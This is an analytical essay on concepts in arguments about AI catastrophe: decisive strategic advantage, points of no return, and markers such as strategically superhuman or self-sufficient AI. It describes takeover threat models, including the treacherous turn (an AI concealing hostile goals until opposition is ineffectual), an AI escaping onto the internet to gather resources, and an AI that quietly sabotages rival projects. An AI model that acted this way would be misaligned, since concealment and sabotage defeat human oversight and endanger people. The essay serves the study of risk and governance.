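# Alternatives to decisive strategic advantage in arguments about AI catastrophe

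## Decisive strategic advantage and what it leaves out

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do lasting harm to humanity or even end it. Arguments for this view have to explain how AI systems would gain enough power to do so. For years the usual explanation relied on a decisive strategic advantage, in which one AI system, or the project that runs it, becomes so much stronger than everyone else that it can take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). Other writers have since proposed different concepts to fill the same role in the argument, including a point of no return, after which people can no longer avert the bad outcome; "prepotent" AI, which no group of humans could stop; the permanent disempowerment of humanity; the share of control that people keep; and "loss of control", the usual term in policy.

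Whether a catastrophe must involve a decisive strategic advantage affects which futures count as disasters. Thousands of AI systems could slowly take over the running of companies and ministries, until people have no real say in anything. If a catastrophe requires a conqueror, this outcome would not count as one.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom defines a project as having a decisive strategic advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, quote this line and interpret "it" as the AI. Bostrom uses "it" to refer to a machine intelligence project, so a government or company that controls its AI could also have the advantage.

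A decisive strategic advantage is an ability, which its holder may or may not use. A holder who used it successfully would create what Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can ward off every threat to its own supremacy. The standard example of an unused advantage is the early American lead in atomic weapons. Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war, but President Eisenhower balked at the likely death toll. According to *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), Bostrom argued that the things that dissuade a human organisation from seizing the world would restrain an AI less.

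"Complete world domination" is imprecise, and later writers have defined the standard more precisely in different ways. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. Pimpale requires the ability, and the plausible political will, to stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing one's own development. The joint leadership of an enforceable AI treaty would have a decisive strategic advantage by Pimpale's standard, but it could hardly counter every move its opponents might make, as the first definition requires.

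In recent policy writing, the holder of a decisive strategic advantage is often a state. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first actor to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, gains the advantage and keeps its AI obedient. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers the same strategy for a nation and warns that it may be fundamentally flawed, because advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own. Arguments about AI catastrophe mostly concern the possibility that such an AI gains the advantage itself.

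### How the concept joined capability to outcome

These arguments concern existential catastrophe, meaning an event or process that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. A pandemic that killed everyone would be one. So would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever end, even if billions of people lived under it. A war that killed a hundred million people and left the rest free to rebuild would be horrific but not existential.

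*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique, reconstructs Bostrom's argument for how AI could cause a catastrophe. AI turns out to be easy to improve, so it undergoes an "intelligence explosion", a rapidly accelerating rise in intelligence. This gives the AI a decisive strategic advantage, and whoever has that advantage determines the fate of humanity. Bostrom adds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources. Humans depend on many of those resources and are made of some of them. An AI with the advantage could therefore have both the power and the reason to act in ways that wipe people out.

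This chain depends on decisive strategic advantage, because an AI that has it is strong enough that armies, police forces and the people who can cut its power no longer matter. Without that step, the argument would have to explain how the AI gets past them. The concept also yields a prediction about timing, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn: an AI with hostile goals has reason to behave well until human opposition has become ineffectual, and only then to act. *Don't Fear the Reaper* treats the nuances of the last link, from advantage to humanity's fate, as beyond its scope.

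Much of the early dispute was about how fast an AI's intelligence would grow. Bostrom modelled the rate of growth as optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). Suppose the AI does most of the work itself, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence I, while recalcitrance R stays fixed. Then dI/dt = cI/R for some constant c, and intelligence grows exponentially. How much a head start matters depends on the doubling time. A thirty-day lead makes a system about a billion times more capable than its rival if capability doubles every day, but only about 6% more capable if it doubles every year.

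This is why people discuss "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes days or weeks at most, so a laboratory could go from having a capable assistant to having a system that outthinks every government within a week. A slow takeoff lasts years and has visible effects on the way. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of economies that grow by 10–30% a year before they accelerate further. Bostrom used different labels, which can mislead readers of the older debate. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, his "slow" meant decades or centuries and his "moderate" meant months or years, so what people now call slow was mostly his moderate case. *Superintelligence 6* also disputes the argument for a relatively fast takeoff.

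Barrett and Baum turned the argument into a fault tree, an engineering diagram that shows which combinations of failures lead to an accident. The catastrophe at the top requires both that a takeoff produces a superintelligence with decisive strategic advantage over humanity and that the superintelligence acts unsafely. The advantage requires that such a takeoff is possible, that someone builds the initial AI, and that containment fails. Unsafe action requires that people fail to make the AI's goals safe, that the AI does not make them safe itself, and that nothing deters it. If any of these six conditions is absent, the tree yields no catastrophe. The tree would miss a lot as a general account of AI catastrophe, but Barrett and Baum present it as a model of one much-discussed type of scenario and allow that other AI scenarios may do great harm.

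### An attack that the attacker does not survive

Suppose an AI launches an attack calculated to destroy human civilisation, and the attack succeeds but the AI perishes too, perhaps because nobody is left to run the power stations. The AI would have wiped out humanity without ever dominating it. Sotala used a case like this in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* to argue that the usual capability claim is stronger than it needs to be.

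Nothing in the case requires the AI to have been able to dominate, though a defender could say that it had this ability and wasted it. Ruling a civilisation takes different skills from wrecking one, and is probably much harder. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry also says that domination may be far harder to achieve than destruction, since it may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones.

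An AI would also not always have reason to wait until it could win outright. In a summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala describes AI systems that might each achieve domination with enough preparation, but that risk a rival moving first. In an invented example, an AI that strikes now has a 10% chance of success. If it waits a year, its chance rises to 40% provided no rival has acted, but there is an 80% chance that one will have. Waiting therefore gives it a 20% × 40% = 8% chance of success, so it does better to strike now. The attack will most likely fail, but it may still kill millions of people.

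Sotala's substitute is a "major strategic advantage", enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophic risk is one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause ten million or more deaths. The concept covers the mutual-destruction case and AI systems that are dangerous in only one domain, such as biological warfare. But it sets a lower threshold for the outcome as well as for the capability. Ten million deaths would not destroy humanity's long-term potential, and by this standard whoever controls a nuclear arsenal already has a major strategic advantage. Sotala notes that such a person could start a world war without superhuman intelligence. Sotala replies that lesser disasters can weaken institutions and coordination enough for a later one to be worse, which is plausible but needs a separate argument.

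### Many AI systems and no master

The definition also requires a dominant party, but in a multipolar scenario several AI systems or AI-using groups hold power and none dominates the rest. For example, two superpowers and a dozen companies might have AI of similar strength, and each could frustrate the others.

Pimpale argues that slow takeoff makes such a world more likely because several projects can take off together without any of them building up a massive lead. In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold rise in productivity, and that a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano saw little reason to think AI was exceptional in this respect unless change was rapid. Daniel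 Kokotajlo later replied that a slow takeoff can still produce a decisive strategic advantage.

*The polarity problem* suggests that multipolar outcomes are probably safer because humans are less likely to lose their power in them. But Sotala's 2018 summary includes a story in which humans lose power without any one party dominating. Corporations, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AI systems because doing so is profitable. People know this is risky, but much of society has come to depend on the systems, which gradually take over all the decisions.

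One way to keep the older concept is to say that AI systems hold the advantage as a class. Barrett and Baum write of one or more superintelligences with an advantage over humanity, and Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), counted a gradual economic handover among four routes by which AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans. This works well enough if the systems act together. If they are rivals, they cannot use the advantage as a group and no one can achieve world domination, but people may still be powerless.

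The term "AI takeover" covers only some of the cases that decisive strategic advantage leaves out. It means that one or more AI systems actively seize power over humanity. The classic example is an AI that escapes onto the internet, secretly gathers resources and then strikes, but a coalition of AI systems that overthrew governments would also qualify. The term fits Sotala's handover poorly, because people give the power away and nobody has to seize it.

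### The date of the disaster

A decisive strategic advantage also marks the moment when domination becomes possible, but this may be the wrong moment to focus on for anyone who hopes to prevent it. In another of Sotala's stories, Google follows the advice of a strategic AI, grows more powerful, and takes increasingly questionable steps. At some point the company becomes too powerful for society to stop, but it becomes the dominant world power only later, after the AI's code has quietly sabotaged competing projects. A regulator's last chance to intervene came well before Google became dominant, and Kokotajlo has argued that forecasts should track that earlier moment.

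Some people place the point of no return even earlier. Amadori and colleagues report a common view among those who expect extinction that switching on a superintelligence before anyone has solved the problem of giving it the right goals is already irreversible, even if the machine has not conquered anything yet.

The date of decisive strategic advantage can also be too early, because a catastrophe may still be avoided after it. Barrett and Baum allow for a superintelligence that has both the advantage and unsafe goals but is deterred from causing a catastrophe. If a human organisation holds the advantage, its members might still talk it out of using that advantage.

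### Four tests for a replacement

A concept that is to do this job better has to answer four questions.

1. Does it pick out outcomes that are really catastrophic? A benevolent holder of a decisive strategic advantage might do no harm. Barrett and Baum assume, for the sake of their model, that a loss of human control over the future is no catastrophe in itself, and they call the position contestable. A concept that builds on lost control has to contest it.

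2. Does it say when action stops working? The answer has to specify whose action. The engineers who train a system, the government that licenses it and the public that lives with it may each have a different last chance.

3. Can anyone observe it in time? Decisive strategic advantage does poorly here. A hostile AI would have reason to conceal its strength, and Pimpale notes that some capabilities, such as a secret drone swarm, work only while they stay secret. Hindsight does not settle the matter either. In the discussion under Grace's post, one reader held that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs; another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42.

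4. Does it cover slow and many-sided cases? It should give a verdict on a world that changes over decades, with many AI systems and no single culprit, and the verdict should not be "safe" merely because nobody won.

Broadening the concept brings in less severe cases. A concept broad enough to include every gradual transfer of power to machines will also include some transfers that people would choose and never regret.

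## The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that people who want to prevent an AI takeover should plan around the day they lose the ability to do much about it. Kokotajlo called this day the point of no return. It could come years before any AI holds power, and also years before the milestones that forecasters usually watch, such as the deployment of a superhuman general AI or a world economy that doubles in four years.

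The argument grew out of career advice. If powerful AI is coming soon, a plan that takes many years to produce results is a poor one, because the results may come too late. Kokotajlo agreed, but warned against taking "too late" to mean the day when AI systems hold political control, order people about and have a monopoly on violence. Suppose a student expects an AI takeover in ten years and is considering a six-year doctorate in AI safety. The degree would leave four years for useful work before the takeover, but if the point of no return is only five years away, the student would graduate a year too late to help prevent it.

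Kokotajlo later added that AI forecasts should concern points of no return that AI causes. When deciding, the student should also consider that a nuclear war or a pandemic could end the work first.

### Three ways to be too late

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a laboratory has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it contained. Nobody knows how to align it, that is, to give it goals that are safe for people. Other developers will soon build and release their own agents, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The laboratory could oppose those agents only with its own, which is just as unsafe. Kokotajlo thinks it is already too late to prevent an AI conquest, even though the conquest may take years, the only superhuman AI is still contained, and no AI has a decisive strategic advantage.

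This verdict depends on what people would do with those years. A long conquest would also give researchers time to learn how to align AI and governments time to react to what they saw. Kokotajlo has to assume that none of this would be enough, which is more plausible if the conquest takes two years than if it takes twenty.

In another example, many weak, narrow AI systems, none of them a superhuman agent, have spread through the economy and are starting to drive a slow takeoff. Their abilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. So much money depends on them that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow the work down or keep AI out of positions of power. The people who worry about AI wish they had done more research or built a political movement when the opposition was weaker. Passing the necessary law is still physically possible, but a parliament won't do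 it because too many people would lose money.

The last example requires even fewer capabilities from AI, which is good at persuasion and not much else. In it, persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. The factions with the most money and data have the best tools, and their favourite topics take up everyone's attention. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community working on AI risk has fallen apart or become worse at seeking the truth. Such a group would struggle to notice that it had passed its point of no return, because it would have lost the judgement needed to do so.

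Kokotajlo's post is not quite consistent in how it describes the point of no return. It opens by defining it as the day the group loses the ability to reduce AI risk significantly, but its conclusion also mentions the date on which the group has significantly less influence over the future than it used to have. The second date can come before the first. If a group could once have lowered the risk by ten percentage points and can now lower it by four, it has much less influence than before but can still reduce the risk significantly.

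### Ord and the time of action

Kokotajlo cites the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in support. In an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained an estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of not getting through the century with its potential intact. Ord counted extinction and an irrevocable collapse of civilisation, but also a case in which climate change has passed a point of no return and its worst effects are still to come. Ord said the idea was to "focus on the time of action" rather than the time of the event.

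An asteroid is Ord's clearest case. By Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe happens on the last day people could either launch a mission to deflect the asteroid or start storing enough food to survive the impact, not when people die. Suppose a deflection mission takes ten years to prepare and a big enough food store takes three. People lose the chance to deflect the asteroid ten years before the impact, but they can still start storing food until three years before it, so that is humanity's point of no return.

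Some threats have no deadline for prevention because no known method would stop them. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that none of the known deflection methods would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten an existential catastrophe. An asteroid ten kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of one that is one kilometre across, so it is a thousand times harder to push off course. There is no last day for launching a mission against it unless someone first invents a better method.

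Ord dates catastrophes this way because he sees humanity's potential as the value of the best futures it could realistically reach, a description he gives in another podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity loses those futures when the last route to them closes, even if everyone is still alive and healthy.

Ord and Kokotajlo agree that the time for action matters more than the time of the event. Ord asks when humanity runs out of options, while Kokotajlo asks when "we AI risk reducers" do, which will usually be sooner because they are a small group.

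Ord also gives a reason to doubt that political opposition is permanent. He expects near misses as AI and biotechnology mature, and he thinks these will probably alert people to the danger. If he is right, a frightening accident might end the opposition in Kokotajlo's slow-takeoff example and give campaigners another chance after they thought they had missed it.

### A ball and a net

Kokotajlo's argument also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum that holds a yearly review of older posts. One reviewer of *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* accepted that the time to prevent something is before it happens, but objected that Kokotajlo treated the point of no return as a feature of the world. The reviewer argued that it is a feature of somebody's planning and exists only relative to a set of possible interventions.

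The reviewer asked when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground. The answer depends on what would be used to stop it. If we ignore air resistance, a 1 kg ball gains 9.8 kg m/s of momentum every second. A net that can hold 19.6 kg m/s can therefore stop the ball only during the first 2 seconds, and one that can hold 29.4 kg m/s only during the first 3. If the ball starts 100 metres up, it lands after about 4.5 seconds with a momentum of about 44 kg m/s. A net that can hold that much can stop the ball at any time before it lands, so with that net there is no point of no return before the landing.

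The point of no return is hard to use for planning because its date can depend on what people decide to do. For example, a group that wants to know how long it has to develop better safety methods can't treat the deadline as fixed, because better methods might push it back.

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with the substance but had not made the mistake. The post defines the point relative to a "we", a group or even a single person, whose present influence might shrink drastically. The reviewer was wary of this defence, reasoning that a writer who understood the problem deeply would usually have foreseen the criticism and written something different. Another commenter sided with Kokotajlo because they thought the post's first sentence already tied the point to what a particular group can do.

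Kokotajlo's reply is right but incomplete. Naming the group doesn't settle the date of the point of no return, because the date also depends on the group's money, contacts and knowledge. The same group of researchers may have a later deadline if it can get a law passed than if it can only publish papers.

When the point of no return arrives depends partly on what counts as being able to do something. One commenter observed that by the loosest standard there is basically never a point of no return, since we "could" always type in the code of a safe AI. But nobody knows what that code is. For planning purposes, an intervention should count only if the people attempting it have a realistic chance of finding it and carrying it out in time.

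### Influence that drains away

The reviewer also doubted that influence disappears at any identifiable moment. Someone who is pessimistic about alignment should think that most of the chance to avert disaster has already been lost. Some of it was lost when OpenAI launched, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside all his other work for the alignment problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. A takeover would happen on a definite date that a historian could record, but the reviewer thought it would be surprising, and would need explaining, if the loss of influence had such a date too.

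Kokotajlo allows in his post that control might be lost gradually over several years, and that this may have started years ago. The reviewer criticized him for adding this as an afterthought, arguing that gradual loss is the normal case and that a single date is at best an approximation to it.

The date of the point of no return can depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of threshold. Suppose a group's influence halves every year. If the threshold is 25% of its original influence, the group reaches it after 2 years, and if it is 10%, after about 3.3 years, since log₂(10) ≈ 3.3. Nothing special happens on either date. The biggest yearly loss comes before both of them, in the first year, when the group loses half its original influence.

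Influence can also fall suddenly. If the group keeps all its influence for three years and then loses 95% of it in a week, both cut-offs give the same week. The reviewer's objection therefore matters less when the decline is more sudden. Kokotajlo's contained agent is closer to this case, because most of the options disappear in the short time before rivals finish their own systems. In his slow takeoff, influence declines gradually, so two sensible people could agree about every event and still date the point of no return years apart.

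Kokotajlo responded to the objection that most of the loss is already in the past by saying that he measures the loss against the influence the group has now. The point of no return comes when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up", so a group that was far more influential five years ago may not have reached it yet.

This works only if "now" means a fixed date, which a forecast has to specify. A group whose influence halves every year is always two years away from losing three-quarters of what it currently has. If it resets the starting date every January, it will never reach the point of no return, even after ten years, when it has less than a thousandth of its original influence.

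Influence may also recover. Researchers may understand AI much better in three years than they do today, and a change of government may bring their allies to power. A group whose influence falls below 10% and then recovers never passed a point of no return.

### A more exact version

With these corrections, the point of no return can be defined using I(t), the amount by which a named group could lower the probability of the bad outcome if, from time t onwards, it followed the best plan it could realistically find. For a starting date t = 0 and a cut-off c, such as 10%, the point of no return is the earliest time after which I(t) stays below c × I(0) for good. If a group can lower the risk by five percentage points at the start, then with a 10% cut-off it reaches the point of no return when it can never again lower the risk by as much as half a percentage point.

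The concept should also apply only while the bad outcome remains likely. If somebody discovers a reliable way to align AI, the risk might drop from 30% to 0.1%. The group then can't lower the risk by much, because hardly any is left. This would satisfy the formula, and also Kokotajlo's opening definition if we take it literally, even though the discovery would be a great success.

The practical advice holds despite both objections. People usually lose much of their power to prevent a disaster well before it happens, so a plan that ignores this may produce results too late to change anything. Using a single date for the point of no return is harder to defend, because it can lead a group to reject a good plan.

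Suppose the group whose influence halves every year could take a five-year training programme that would make it fifty times as effective. After five years it would have 1/32 of its present influence without the programme, and 50/32, or about 1.6 times its present influence, with it. If the group can make only one big effort, it should train first, even though the programme ends well after the 10% cut-off at 3.3 years, because that cut-off assumed the group would not become more effective. If the programme made the group only ten times as effective, the group would end up with about a third of its present influence and would do better to act now.

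Planners can also do without a cut-off. The research group Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both the probability of each scenario for when general AI arrives and its "leverage", the expected impact of a given strategy if that scenario happens. For example, general AI might have a 30% chance of arriving within three years and a 70% chance of arriving later. A public campaign would lower the risk by 4 percentage points in the early scenario and 1 point in the late one, so its expected effect is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 points. A slow research programme would lower the risk by 0.5 points in the early scenario and 3 in the late one, for an expected effect of 2.25 points. The research is therefore the better choice, although it would come too late to do much good if general AI arrived early.

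This method needs more guesses than a single date does, and the guesses about leverage will often be poor. A single date is easier to remember and teach, and it does little harm if the people who use it can say which group it applies to and what they assume the group could do.

### Rescue and luck

A group can pass its point of no return and still be saved by others, because the concept concerns what the group can do, not how things turn out. For example, managers at an AI company might stop listening to its safety team in March, while the government could still shut down the company's data centres until June. If the team cannot reach the government, it passes its point of no return in March, though the government may still save everyone in April. If the team can still persuade a minister, it has not passed that point, because influence through other people counts.

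If everyone is held to the same fixed standard, such as being able to lower the risk by at least one percentage point, humanity's point of no return can't come earlier than that of any group within it, because humanity can do whatever the group can. It may come later than all of theirs if groups that are powerless separately could succeed together. A standard relative to each party's starting influence doesn't guarantee this order. Suppose the cut-off is 10% of that influence. If humanity could once lower the risk by 20 points and can now lower it by only 1, it has passed the cut-off, while a small group that could only ever manage 1 point may have lost nothing. An argument about existential catastrophe depends on when humanity passes its point of no return, not when a smaller group does. In Kokotajlo's variant, where the community of risk reducers falls apart, the collapse would be a disaster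 for that community's plans, but a healthier group elsewhere might still reduce the risk.

Luck is a harder case, because humanity could pass the point of no return and still escape catastrophe without anyone doing anything. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI will turn out hostile. People could once have lowered this to 30%, but now the best they can do is 49%. Humanity is past its point of no return by most cut-offs, yet there is still about an even chance that the AI will be harmless. Kokotajlo treats the point of no return as the real date of AI takeover, but in this example no takeover would follow about half the time. His contained-agent example is different because he says the game is over, which means the outcome is no longer in doubt.

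It is unclear whether Ord would have to call the coin-toss case an existential catastrophe. Good futures are still possible, so in one sense humanity's potential is intact. But in the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord also explains potential in terms of the collective actions humans could take, and no remaining action would make much difference. It is more natural to say that if the bad outcome follows, the catastrophe began at the point of no return, and if it doesn't, people lost control of a serious danger but were lucky enough to escape it.

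## Markers proposed for the point of no return

The point of no return is hard to forecast because its date depends on who is acting and what they could do. It would be easier for forecasters to use if it were tied to something observable. One proposed marker is AI that is better at strategy than any group of humans. Another is AI that could keep itself running without human labour, and a third is whether governments could still restrain AI development if they wanted to.

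### Strategically superhuman agents

The LessWrong post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes the first marker, a "strategically superhuman" AI agent, meaning one that can outdo even the most capable human groups at acting strategically in the real world. This involves the skills of leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen, including predicting what people will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over years.

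The post argues for this marker over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly every mental task. The term AGI leaves open which abilities matter, and a dangerous AI could lack many of them. For example, an AI that can't physically solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade a person to solve it. Someone waiting for AGI may therefore still be waiting for AI to master irrelevant skills after it has mastered the dangerous ones.

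The author would date humanity's loss to the day somebody creates such an agent with neither goals compatible with human interests nor enforced limits on what it can do. People might live on for years afterward, but "more like pawns than players".

One commenter objected that an uncontrolled agent on a laptop, with hardly any money, would not mean that humanity had lost. The author replied that strategic action depends on circumstances, so an agent counts only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. This answers the objection but makes the marker harder to use, because a laboratory can test how well an AI plans and persuades but not how much money and how many allies it will have two years after release. If the agent needs those two years to become powerful, it is also wrong to date humanity's loss to the day the agent was created.

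Another commenter pointed out that people with AI tools become better strategists too, so AI might never surpass them. The author accepted this in principle but expected that AI agents could copy most of the improvements.

The author admits that the concept is as vague as other milestones. A bigger problem is the claim that AI will pose no existential risk before there are agents with human-level strategic ability. Kokotajlo's persuasion tools could ruin public debate without being agents, and the AI in Sotala's example, which is dangerous only in biological warfare, doesn't need to be good at building coalitions.

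### AI that no longer needs people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR proposed a more physical marker, the self-sufficient AI population, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, make chips from it and put up buildings to house them. AI systems that could maintain the power stations with the right robots may still not be self-sufficient if people are doing that work.

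An AI that killed everyone before it could manage without human labour would probably destroy itself. AI Impacts points out that the chips AI runs on last about five to seven years, and that people make the replacements and run the power grid. An AI could practise these jobs first, but people could more easily notice an AI learning to make chips than one lying about its goals. The argument applies only to an AI that cares about its long-term survival, so it does not cover Sotala's attacker, which dies with its victims.

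Self-sufficiency also matters because people can bargain with their labour for as long as AI needs it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on their work, taxes and military service. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and can act more independently of them, and an economy of self-sufficient AI would not need people at all.

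People might lose their bargaining power earlier than that. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. People need some share x of it to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI gives them that share, it can use the remaining 1 − x at full productivity. If it cuts them off, it keeps everything but produces only a fraction θ of what it could produce with their help. If x is enough to keep human labour and institutions going, an AI that cares nothing for people gains from giving them that share only if θ < 1 − x.

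Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them. The deal then stops being worthwhile once AI can produce 75% of its full output alone. On Mohseni's illustrative path, this happens even sooner because the AI also becomes a stronger bargainer. People still have some leverage at that stage, and the AI still pays them enough to keep them working, but they are worse off than before AI.

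People could also bargain by threatening damage, and they might still be able to do so after they stopped being useful as workers. In the model, a fully independent AI would still accept a deal that kept people at their old standard of living if they could otherwise destroy more than a quarter of its full output. Self-sufficiency is therefore a different threshold from prepotence, the point at which nobody could stop the AI. Mohseni assumes rather than proves that such threats weaken as AI becomes more capable.

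How many people AI needs may matter more than whether it needs any. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes the decisions and directs people wearing cameras and earpieces to do the physical work. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. If they needed only a few hundred, an AI could coerce those few or find willing helpers, and a strike by everyone else would achieve nothing. She calls full self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and expects weaker versions of it to be more useful for policy.

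Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Lee doubts that robots will soon match human hands or work for years without expensive repairs, while Cotra thinks their main weakness is their "brains". They agree on much of the evidence to watch, including how many humanoid robots companies build and how good they are. This agreement makes self-sufficiency easier to track than strategic skill, although Cotra expects a period when people still do a few jobs and nobody knows whether AI could manage without them.

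### The option to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain development of the most advanced AI if they came to believe that continuing it was unacceptably risky. Under the plan he has in mind, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the ban, and check each other's compliance. He lists 15 pathways by which this plan could become much harder or impossible to carry out, sorts them into four groups, and rates how easily each could be reversed.

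| Group | What goes wrong | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | Governments can't track or monitor AI chips | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Training thresholds | Limits on computing power no longer prevent dangerous AI | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dangerous models | Someone builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous AI | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Political feasibility | Governments are unwilling to act or can't agree | 0 | 2 | 3 |
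| Total | | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Continued algorithmic progress is one of the five markers that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse. Once researchers have published a method, nobody can erase knowledge of it. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest of these rates, a task that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 41 in five years.

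Society's dependence on AI is rated "difficult". If hospitals, banks and armies rely on AI, restrictions become more expensive and voters may oppose them. Barnett's plan would reduce this cost by letting people keep using existing systems that are not dangerous.

He rates states' refusal of international inspection as reversible. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite distrusting each other. A government that refuses inspectors now may accept them once it is more worried.

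These ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he gives no survey or measurements to support them. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues in its *Summary* (2026) of its earlier governance research that the only acceptable course is to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it. Someone who thought restraint less urgent might accept the list of pathways but rate several of them differently.

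Calling an event "reversible" can also make it sound safer than it is. Barnett lists the refusal of inspections as a possible direct cause of somebody building a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates building such a model as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. A government could change its mind about inspectors after two years and find that such a model already existed.

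Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. This would include AI that automates AI research, which may be close. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) expects AI research to become fully automated and describes this as crossing "a Rubicon".

Governments may also lack legal powers that they could still acquire. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not finish restoring access until 1 July. The government had relied on export controls, and Perez finds that no US law sets out a general power to stop AI systems. Congress could pass a law granting that power next year, but it couldn't undo the spread of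 a dangerous model.

### Markers that disagree

These markers could be reached years apart. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra expects AI to surpass people at AI research before it can produce chips, power and robots without human help. An AI might therefore plan better than any government while still depending on millions of workers. If Lee is right about robots, that dependence could last for decades.

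The order could also be different. Companies might automate mines, chip factories and power stations with AI systems that are excellent engineers but poor judges of people. These systems could survive without humans, yet a competent government could still outmanoeuvre them and switch them off. This is less likely than it sounds, because Cotra's definition requires the systems to keep going indefinitely, which would take long-term planning and new science, but not skill at persuading voters or building coalitions.

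Governments could lose the option to restrain AI before either of the other markers arrives. For example, chips might spread and training methods improve until, in 2030, no treaty could control who trains dangerous AI. A strategically superhuman agent might follow in 2034 and self-sufficient AI in 2050. Alternatively, a strict treaty might take effect in 2029 and prevent any such agent, while ordinary industrial automation produces self-sufficient AI in 2045. Governments could then still restrain AI development after people's labour had lost its bargaining value.

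The markers differ because they track different kinds of influence. Someone campaigning for a treaty should watch Barnett's pathways, while a trade union that hopes to bargain with AI companies should watch how many workers those companies can't replace. Losing either kind of influence doesn't guarantee a bad outcome, since the AI might still be harmless.

### Acting before the threshold is visible

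Barnett concludes that governments may recognise the point at which they lose their option only after they have passed it, because nobody knows how far chips can spread before tracking them becomes hopeless, or what a model will be able to do until a company trains it. Cotra argues in her later Planned Obsolescence post that the moment when AI systems first become barely able to do AI research alone could also pass unnoticed, because no company will have reason to let them try.

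Barnett therefore wants governments to act early by tracking AI chips, keeping chip production in few places, developing ways to monitor how people use chips, requiring companies to report on their models' abilities, and beginning talks between the United States and China. None of this would halt AI development. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), which announces an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, adds that governments need years to build the necessary institutions, so they must start before the dangerous systems arrive.

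Uncertainty about the date doesn't by itself justify starting now, since the same argument would have applied in 1990. Suppose the measures take four years to set up and cost 10 units a year, and losing the option would mean a loss of 1,000 units. If a government waits a year, it saves 10 units but leaves the option unprotected in the fifth year. If the chance of losing the option in that year is 3%, the expected loss from waiting is 30 units, so the government should start now. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is only 5 units, so the government should wait and reconsider next year. Barnett's case therefore needs evidence that the threshold may be fairly near. He cites the spread of chips to more countries and the race among companies to automate AI research.

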